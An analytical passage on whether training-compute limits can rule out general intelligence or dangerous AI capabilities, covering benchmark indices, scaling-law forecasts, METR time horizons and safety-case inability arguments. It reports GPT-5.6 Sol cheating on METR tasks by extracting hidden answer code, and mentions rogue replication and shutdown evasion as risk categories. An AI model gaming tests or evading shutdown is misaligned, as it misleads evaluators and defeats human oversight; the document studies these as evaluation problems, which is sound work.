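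The index has a margin of error, so a model near the threshold may be impossible to classify. Epoch AI gives Claude Opus 4.5 a value of 149.97, with a 90% interval from 148.0 to 152.7. The values can also change when new tests and scores are added. Globaia, a dashboard that uses Epoch AI's data, lists the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 122 points, whereas Epoch AI's table to August 2026 lists it at 126. Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a rival index, reported correcting answer keys and re-anchoring one of its rating scales in a revision. An exclusion in index points therefore needs to specify the edition as well as the number.

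A threshold of 150 points also has to be translated into abilities, because the number alone doesn't describe what a model can do. Epoch AI lists the benchmark scores that correspond to particular index values. One version of GPT-5 mini, at 142 points, scored 78% on practice papers for a mathematics olympiad's qualifying round and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. Ho and colleagues accept that it is unclear what an ability of 3 on their scale would mean in practice.

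They also accept that no single number fully describes a model. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that used images. Another analysis of nearly the same data found two main dimensions, a general one and a second that its author called "Claudiness", for models that are strong at code and weak at vision and mathematics. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that three components explained about 95% of the variation between models in the leaderboard scores, but only the first clearly rose with compute. An exclusion based on compute therefore provides some information about the general component and very little about the other two.

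Most benchmarks don't test some abilities. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether a system improves with experience, and reported that current systems struggle. A model can have this weakness despite a high index value, or have one dangerous skill despite a low value.

### Can anyone predict the score?

A compute-based exclusion that uses a benchmark threshold has to predict benchmark scores, which have a reputation for being hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the difficulty to how multiple-choice tests work. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 4% and the most probable wrong answer 3%, while a larger model gives the same two answers 10% and 12%. The larger model's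 loss on the right answer is lower, at 2.3 instead of 3.2, but it picks the wrong answer. Predicting the score therefore requires knowing how the probabilities of the wrong answers change with compute, as well as that of the right one.

They measured this effect with five model families and twelve benchmarks. On one science exam, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the probability of the right answer by the total probability of all the listed answers, only 40% of the questions still had a correlation that high. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

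*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. The set-up also mattered. A test of common sense gave an irregular curve in one study and a regular one in another that used a different number of answer choices.

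There are several replies, and they all succeed within limits. Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters by one recipe and found that accuracy Q followed a simple law:

−ln Q = A / C^α

A and α are constants that differ between benchmarks, and multiple-choice scores are first adjusted for guessing. When fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, the law predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger with an average error of 2 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems. However, the largest run used only about 1/25 of 10^24 FLOP, and the fit excluded results within 5 points of random guessing, which is where a sudden improvement would begin.

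*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trains a neural network, instead of fitting a fixed formula, to predict a model's later scores from its earlier ones. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped curves. But the method needs scores from the earlier part of a training run, so it is of little use to a regulator assessing a run that hasn't started.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews this dispute and notes that the relation between loss and ability still holds well as long as the pre-training data stay the same, as does the relation between losses on different datasets. Someone who wants an exclusion to cover every developer can't assume the data will stay the same, because choosing better data is one of the main ways to get more from a fixed amount of compute.

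Sudden improvements are especially dangerous for an exclusion because they can't be predicted from earlier scores. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model must get every one right. At 90% reliability per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. A benchmark that scored each step separately would have shown steady progress. Lourie and colleagues note that this change in scoring removes some jumps but not all of them. A combined index has the advantage of also smoothing the trend, because it averages dozens of benchmarks, but the danger may come from the one skill that jumped.

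### Leaked questions and wrong answers

Contamination, where a model has seen the test questions or something close to them during training, can make an exclusion fail without any gain in ability. Faulty questions can make an exclusion hold regardless of ability. If a tenth of the official answers are wrong, even a perfect solver will score only about 90%, so "no model will exceed 95%" is true at any amount of compute.

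Researchers can partly test for contamination. Zhang and colleagues compared scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American schools, with scores on an older set of problems. If models released after the competition had learned its answers, they should have done better on it than their other mathematics scores predicted. The 90 models showed a small difference in that direction, but it could easily have been chance (p = 0.15).

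OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in Tier 4, its hardest part. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, withholds the other 20 problems from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems the company could see and 55% of those it couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant, and cheating would have produced a difference in the opposite direction.

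The same benchmark had many faulty questions, even though professional mathematicians had written them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 the organisation found faults in two problems that had affected earlier scores. The changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) shows that in June Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7 more, a total of 38%.

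### FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-2

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes the original set as 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). GPT-5 Pro reached 13% that autumn. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from December 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% in March 2026. QbitAI reported that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum for it to separate them.

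The correction explains only part of the last jump. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 problems, or 38%. Even if it had also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored 30 out of about 43, or 70%.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated the ceiling for the GPT-5 generation by running models many times and counting every problem solved in any run. Across 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other system had solved. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison that could search the web, solved 14 such problems. The estimate was explicitly about the models of the time, but readers could easily have mistaken it for a lasting limit. Ho and colleagues, who placed Tier 4 among the hardest benchmarks on their scale, warned in December 2025 that they had probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests, because hardly any model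 had yet done well on them.

ARC-AGI-2 had a similar history. ARC Prize released it in March 2025. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in a pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. At least two people had solved each puzzle, while the best reasoning models scored below 10%. In February 2026 Google reported a score of 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize released a harder successor, ARC-AGI-3, a month later.

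We can't infer the necessary compute from either case, because companies usually keep the training compute of their best models secret. A score of 97.6% therefore doesn't refute an exclusion with a limit of 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP. But both cases show that a low score today is poor evidence for an exclusion that is supposed to last. A model solved at least half of Tier 4 little more than a year after July 2025, when it would have seemed safe to claim that none would for several years.

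### Which score would mark general intelligence?

No score on any of these benchmarks is an agreed threshold for general intelligence. When a model passes a test that people had called hard, they generally conclude that the test measured less than they thought, and somebody writes a harder one. Tier 4 already has a successor. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* consists of 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, from the list of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem.

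The 3% does not show that Astra lacks general intelligence, since almost every human would score zero. The 97.6% does not show that Astra has it either, because the model solved nearly all of the research mathematics but failed more than a quarter of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary work on a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on that test.

The designers of a hard benchmark look for tasks that current models fail. A later model that passes has overcome those particular failures, but it may have others that nobody thought to test. Requiring a high score on every existing benchmark would be stricter, but those benchmarks would still cover only what people had thought of so far.

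A speaker can still use a benchmark score as the threshold T without calling it general intelligence, but then needs another reason for choosing that score. "Cannot reach 60% on GPQA" matters if someone has shown that systems below 60% can't help with a particular harm, and a multiple-choice exam is unlikely to provide that evidence. A test made of whole jobs, such as finding and fixing a fault in a large program, is a better candidate because it directly measures work a system can do.

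## The length of task a system completes alone as the threshold

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete without help, in human working time. A model has a time horizon of two hours at a 50% success rate if METR predicts from its data that the model will complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. With this measure as T, an exclusion is the claim that no model trained with at most L FLOP will reach a horizon of, say, one working day, which most people can picture more easily than 150 points on an index.

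### From timed people to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled professionals made over 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, but the researchers had to estimate it for 21 tasks. One of the shortest tasks, at three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run much faster.

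Each model then attempted each task about eight times, using software that let it write code and run commands. To each model's results, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b (ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. Setting p to 80% gives the 80% horizon, t = h / 4^(1/b). For the models in the paper, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. The best of them, OpenAI's o3, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes.

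A horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model runs, since models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model matches a person who has two hours. When Kwa and colleagues applied the same method to their human testers, they got a horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although they paid for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low, partly because the payment scheme rewarded people for giving up early on hard tasks.

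### An infinite horizon excludes nothing useful

Kwa and colleagues remark that AGI would have an "infinite" time horizon. If a system succeeds at least 50% of the time on every task that human experts can complete, no task is long enough to bring its success rate below that level. They add that such a system need not be arbitrarily capable.

An infinite horizon is a poor threshold. A system that could complete ten-year projects but not thirty-year ones would have a finite horizon, so the exclusion would be true of it even though it could be extremely dangerous. Nobody could refute the exclusion by testing either, because no suite of tasks is infinitely long. The best available formula relating horizon to compute, described below, gives a finite horizon for any finite training run, so it rules out an infinite horizon at 10^40 FLOP as well as at 10^24.

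The speaker therefore has to choose a finite length and defend it. Kwa and colleagues chose one month, or 167 working hours, as the milestone for their forecasts. They cite the AI researcher Richard Ngo's argument that an AI that can outperform most knowledgeable people who have a month for a task would beat humans at writing large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. A month is also roughly how long a new employee takes to become useful, so such a system might be able to learn how an organisation works. They could not rule out that it could cause catastrophic harm, even at 50% reliability.

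An exclusion needs a threshold below the point of danger, which may come before systems reach a one-month horizon. In the same paper, Kwa and colleagues say that AI will probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours. That is a reason to prefer a threshold of one working day, or eight hours, to one month. A day is also easier to interpret. In a list of the measure's limitations published by METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that a system could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or with none. METR's tasks involve no conversation with a manager, so results on them can't show which.

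### Horizon as a function of compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, provide the link to training compute. They wanted to know how much a slowdown in computing would delay longer horizons, but their model can also serve an exclusion. It starts from

Y = F(aC)

where Y is the 50% horizon, C is training compute and a is a multiplier for better algorithms, so aC is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The growth rates, written g, then satisfy

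g(Y) = γ × (g(C) + g(a))

The next step is to explain g(a). Whitfill and colleagues borrow a standard economic model of ideas, in which

da/dt ∝ a^(1−β) × X^λ

X is the compute that a developer spends on experiments. A larger β means that good ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means that extra experiments help more. Dividing both sides by a shows that the growth rate of a is proportional to X^λ / a^β. That ratio settles down only when its top and bottom grow equally fast, which happens when g(a) = (λ/β) × g(X). If training compute and experimental compute both grow at the same rate g, the result is

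g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

From 2019 to 2025, horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. Since λ and β are constants, γ must also have been constant. A function with a constant γ is a power law, so Y = k(aC)^γ, where k is a constant.

This predicts a straight line when we plot log horizon against log compute for models that use the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested the prediction on two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in size and training compute. They inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and ran METR's own tasks only on the Llama models, less carefully than METR usually does. Across 30 data points, one shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after they gave each pairing of family and benchmark its own starting level.

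The line levelled off at the top, perhaps because the Llama models all learned from the same amount of text, so the larger ones had too little for their size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that, by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, would reach the same loss, and the R² rose to 0.949. They estimated the slope γ at about 0.454, so ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the compute.

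They don't regard this evidence as decisive, because it comes from only two families and some levelling off remains. A curve whose slope falls as compute rises fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. They also assume that compute, not the supply of researchers, limits the search for better algorithms. This assumption excludes a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems improve algorithms ever faster without more computing power. If one happened, *a* could rise steeply while *C* stayed constant, and an exclusion based on the formula would soon no longer hold.

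### A worked exclusion at 10^24 FLOP

Consider the claim that no model trained with at most 10^24 FLOP, by the methods of February 2026, has a 50% horizon of one working day. To use the formula, we need a model whose horizon and compute are both known. In a January update to its task suite, METR (2026) gives the original GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes. OpenAI has not published its training compute, but Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The limit is a twentieth of that, so with GPT-4's methods the expected horizon is

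3.5 × (1/20)^0.454 ≈ 0.9 minutes

Better algorithms raise this figure. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that *a* grows about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. At the central estimate, *a* grows 43-fold and the horizon 5.5-fold over the three years from GPT-4's release to February 2026. The horizon is then about 5 minutes, which is a hundredth of a working day and a two-thousandth of a working month. By the same formula, a one-day horizon would take about 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP.

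The calculation behind this margin fails when we check it against a real model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR puts its horizon at about 12 hours. The formula implies that reaching this horizon took 2,900 times GPT-4's compute. Training compute usually grows four- to fivefold a year, which would give an increase of only 64 to 125 times over the three years between the two models. Anthropic keeps the true figure secret, but the formula almost certainly underestimates how much the methods improved.

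We can avoid projecting three years of progress by starting from Opus 4.6, though we then have to guess its compute.

| Starting point | Expected horizon at 10^24 FLOP | A working day is longer by | A working month is longer by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 minutes | 97 times | 2,000 times |
| Opus 4.6, if it took 10^27 FLOP | 31 minutes | 15 times | 320 times |
| Opus 4.6, if it took 10^26 FLOP | 89 minutes | 5 times | 110 times |

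The exclusion holds in every row. The remaining levelling off would strengthen it slightly, because a steeper slope at low compute puts a smaller model further behind Opus 4.6. But these are estimates of what a typical developer would get from 10^24 FLOP, not lower bounds on the compute that a one-day horizon requires.

The smallest margin might not last long. If a grows 3.5-fold a year, the horizon at fixed compute grows by a factor of about 1.8 a year, and a fivefold gap takes three years to close. Recent progress has been faster. METR's January update estimates that the best models' horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the same update, estimates current growth at about tenfold a year. Growth in training compute would account for a factor of about two, leaving a factor of five for better methods,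 and the gap would close in about a year. The post forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending.

The faster growth also undermines the derivation, which relied on a constant rate. If horizons grow faster while compute grows at the same rate as before, either γ is not constant or something other than compute is driving progress.

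### Beyond the range of the test

The January update enlarged METR's suite to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. After the update, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 and GPT-4's fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, though neither model had changed. An exclusion therefore has to specify which version of the suite it uses.

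The best models soon became almost too capable for even the larger suite to measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could not put a firm upper limit on its ability. The 95% interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR warned people to take the noise in the estimate seriously. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements. It listed the model's time horizon as "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

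The next difficulty was cheating. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Sol's horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such runs.

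| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon (95% interval) | One working day? | One working month? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | Probably | No |
| Discard | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | Yes | Unclear |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Yes | Yes |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of the three numbers robust. The way cheating was counted mattered much less for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its estimate was about 2 hours 45 minutes or 3 hours 48 minutes, depending on how METR counted the 14 of 385 runs that involved cheating.

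None of the three ways to score a run in which the model cheated suits an exclusion perfectly. Counting the run as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for software it never wrote. Discarding the run seems fairest, but in Sol's case it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. The cheating is also evidence of a different skill, since a model that can extract hidden code from a test may be able to get at other things people want to protect. The speaker has to choose a scoring rule before seeing the results.

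METR's latest report, from November, is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful.

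### Below 20 hours

METR has itself treated a short time horizon as evidence of low risk. In August 2025 it measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks from AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold or from "rogue replication", in which a system acquires resources, evades shutdown and operates independently of people. METR explained its reasoning in detail in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

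METR measured the model's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 40 minutes, then projected OpenAI's progress over the next six months. It drew many random samples from its data, calculated a growth rate and a horizon from each, and started the projection 60 days early in case OpenAI already had better models in private use. Its worst case, the 97.5th percentile of the results, was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most other projection methods would also give horizons below 20 hours, and it considered even 20 hours too low for catastrophic harm through either route.

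A system with a 20-hour horizon would still fail at least half of the tasks that take an expert longer than that, such as rebuilding a video game by playing it. METR expected the horizon at 80% reliability to be about a quarter as long. A tenfold speed-up would require almost complete automation, because in some areas reviewing and correcting code takes more than a tenth of the time it takes to write. Rogue replication would require reliable work while fraud investigators and the police were trying to stop it. METR had also found that models do better on software benchmarks than in ordinary life. Some models that could solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic errors when they tried to stock a vending machine.

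METR's careful argument doesn't establish a compute limit. METR based its projection on dates and assumed no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in compute. It also relied on OpenAI's assurance, which it had not independently verified, that the company had shared any technique known to improve the model's results drastically. The projection covered only OpenAI's models. By May 2026 METR estimated the task length for one of Anthropic's models at 16 hours or more, above its worst case for OpenAI's models in April.

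METR's suite at that time also couldn't show whether a model had passed 20 hours, because its measurements were unreliable above 16 hours. When METR concluded in June that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research, it relied mainly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

### Mostly software, and measured in hours

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects that the measure covers software and not general intelligence. A 16-hour horizon, he argues, doesn't show that a model can do most of what people can do in 16 hours, such as watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly. METR's list of limitations supports him. Horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. If that ratio held, a model with a 16-hour software horizon would have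 a horizon of only 10 to 24 minutes on such work.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues scored them on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the surroundings change while the model works or whether a mistake is irreversible. Each additional kind of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. The average task scored 3.2, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The tidiness partly helps the case for an exclusion, because a model that fails at a tidy day-long task will probably fail at a messy one. But failure on these tasks supports an exclusion only for harms that consist of this kind of work. A short time horizon on software tasks is some evidence that a model can't run a long hacking operation, but very little evidence that it can't manipulate people.

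Length is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. One task in METR's own code was to add simple comments to ten files. A staff member took five minutes and an outside contractor took 93, while the models failed in all of about 30 attempts. On several such tasks, contractors were 5 to 18 times slower than staff, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times better. "A day's work" in METR's sense is therefore a day for a capable newcomer, and an experienced employee might finish it in an hour or two.

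In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to measure how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model needs only a little more ability to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but it needs much more to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Two of the three estimates in the worked exclusion, 5 and 31 minutes, lie in or next to the 2-to-30-minute range, so they may describe models of nearly the same ability despite differing sixfold. Either model would need to gain more ability to reach a full day than a constant slope suggests.

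A long operation can also consist of many short tasks. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or many copies of a model could share the work. By the same rule, writing a different fraudulent letter to each of a million people is a short task done a million times, so ruling out day-long tasks would not prevent such a campaign.

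Marcus's other objection is that success half the time is a low bar. METR agrees that some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or more. Recent models also have much shorter horizons when a higher success rate is required. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which quotes METR's data file as of October 2026, lists 50% horizons of 5.9 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Their 80% horizons are nearly the same, at 66 and 70 minutes. METR can't measure a 99% horizon because that would require about 300 varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones.

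Low reliability is less reassuring when the concern is misuse. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, METR's curve predicts that a model will complete about 12% of tasks ten times longer than its 50% horizon. An attacker who can check the results and make 20 attempts would then have a 92% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent, but real attempts are not. GPT-5 always completed about a third of the tasks close to its horizon and always failed another third, where retrying doesn't help. The number of possible attempts also depends on the harm. Someone searching a copy of a program for a security flaw can fail many times unnoticed, while a system trying to evade the police may be caught after one mistake.

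## Dangerous capabilities as the threshold

A speaker can also name specific harms, for example by claiming that no model trained with at most 10^24 FLOP will help a novice make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computer networks, or automate AI research. Most people who ask about general intelligence are worried about abilities like these, so such a claim addresses their concern more directly than one about a benchmark score or a time horizon. However, the speaker must argue separately for each harm.

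### One weak domain or every dangerous one

If general intelligence means competence in every domain, weakness in a single domain, such as cooking, is enough to show that a system lacks it. To show that a system isn't dangerous, the speaker has to show that it is weak in every domain where strength could do serious harm.

The same holds for compute. Let G_i be the least training compute with which a model can become competent in domain i, and H_j the least with which it can become dangerous in harmful domain j. Then

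C_min(general intelligence) ≥ the largest G_i

C_min(danger) = the smallest H_j

An exclusion of general intelligence holds if the compute limit is below the largest G_i, but an exclusion of danger holds only if the limit is below the smallest H_j. Suppose a model needs 10^28 FLOP to learn to run a kitchen, 10^26 to automate AI research, 10^25 to help a novice with a weapon, and 5 × 10^23 to break into hospital networks. A training run limited to 10^24 FLOP would be at least 10,000 times too small for general intelligence, but the resulting model could still break into hospital networks.

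GPT-6 Astra is a real system with this kind of profile. It failed more than a quarter of the ordinary computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0, yet OpenAI has placed it at the higher of the company's two danger levels for cyberattack.

Ruling out several dangerous capabilities also requires more confidence about each domain than ruling out general intelligence does. Someone who is 95% sure that a model will be incompetent in one domain is at least 95% sure that it won't be generally intelligent. But someone who is 95% sure about each of three harmful domains, with independent doubts, is only about 86% sure that the model will be weak in all three. The list of harms may also be incomplete. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, say that a full argument for a system's safety needs a separate case for each area of risk, plus a claim that the areas cover all the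 major risks and that individually acceptable risks remain acceptable together.

Causing a harm usually takes several steps. Making a weapon, for instance, takes knowledge, materials and practical skill. A model that can't do one of the steps can't cause the harm alone, but a person may be able to supply what it lacks. A weakness at one step therefore rules out the harm only if nobody who might use the model can make up for it. This is why many danger thresholds cover how much a model helps people as well as what it can do unaided.

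### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of danger, High and Critical, for each of three abilities. A model at the High level must have strong safeguards before OpenAI releases it. At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards even during development.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human |
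| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by new generations of models arriving in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months |

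OpenAI chose these abilities using five tests. There must be a plausible route from the ability to severe harm, and evaluations must be able to measure the ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must not have been possible with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. "General intelligence" would fail the first two tests until someone defined it and explained how it could lead to severe harm.

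The five tests leave out a second list of abilities that OpenAI is still studying, including help with nuclear or radiological threats, undermining safeguards, and surviving and replicating while resisting shutdown. An exclusion of all three abilities in the table would not cover these. The lists also change. An earlier version of the framework grouped self-improvement and self-replication as "model autonomy", and the 2025 version put them on different lists.

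The definitions also lack a measurable pass mark, since people can disagree about what counts as "meaningful" help or a "reasonably" defended target. This problem is industry-wide. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' published safety policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

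Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. A speaker who excludes "Critical cyber capability" should therefore quote the definition and give its date.

### How OpenAI classified Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company "cannot rule out" the Critical level of cyber capability for Astra, then unreleased. OpenAI had found the evidence too weak to exclude that level, but was not yet claiming that Astra had reached it. Being unable to rule it out was enough for the company to tighten its security and pause any internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

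Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws during it that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system, and built working attacks on both.

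Proving that a model has an ability is much easier than proving that it doesn't. A few successes settled the question for Astra. If the model had failed, OpenAI would still have had to ask whether the experts had picked the right targets and whether a more persistent attacker would have got further.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, seven months before it classed Astra as Critical. Its announcements show that a model has reached the Critical level, so an exclusion can no longer rest on the argument that nobody has done so with any amount of compute. But the announcements don't give Astra's training compute, so they don't refute an exclusion of that level at 10^24 FLOP.

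### The parts of an inability argument

An inability argument is a case that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a given harm. It is one type of safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, and developers should maintain them from the start of a system's development until its retirement.

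*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the main types of safety argument with reasons to believe a robber won't steal a diamond: the robber is an infant, is in jail, or simply doesn't steal, or the head of a security firm vouches that the diamond is safe. The infant corresponds to an inability argument, which has to hold even if the developer lets anyone download the model and removes every restriction on it. A compute-based exclusion has to meet the same standard, because a limit on training compute doesn't restrict who uses the model or how.

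The argument starts with a threat model, which describes how the harm would happen. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, the threat model specifies an attacker, a method and a target. For example, a technically competent person without security training might use an AI model to find flaws in the systems that run critical infrastructure. The developer concentrates on the easiest routes to unacceptable harm, because an AI model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. This inference can fail because tasks that are hard for people are sometimes easy for models.

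New kinds of attack are a bigger problem, since nobody can list them in advance. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching for them after release and taking the model offline if necessary, but they accept that a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

The next part is a set of proxy tasks, safe stand-ins for the harmful act. For cyberattack, Goemans and colleagues use "capture the flag" exercises, where the model must find a string of text hidden in a system. Proxy tasks are valid only if a model that fails them is also unable to carry out the real attack. Tasks harder than the attack would make a dangerous model look safe. A developer under commercial pressure also has a reason to choose tasks that its model does badly.

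The developer then sets a score that the model must not reach. In the template, this is the score at which the model would raise a non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". To find it, evaluators have to measure how well non-experts and apprentices do without the model. These experiments are expensive, and volunteers may not try as hard as criminals would.

A model that only just fails a test may pass it after a small improvement, so the argument also needs a margin of safety. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring this margin with easier versions of the task. For example, a model that can find a flaw only when someone points it to the right file is some way from attacking a real network on its own. The margin has to cover gains from better supporting software and from any further training, which users can do themselves if they have a copy of the model.

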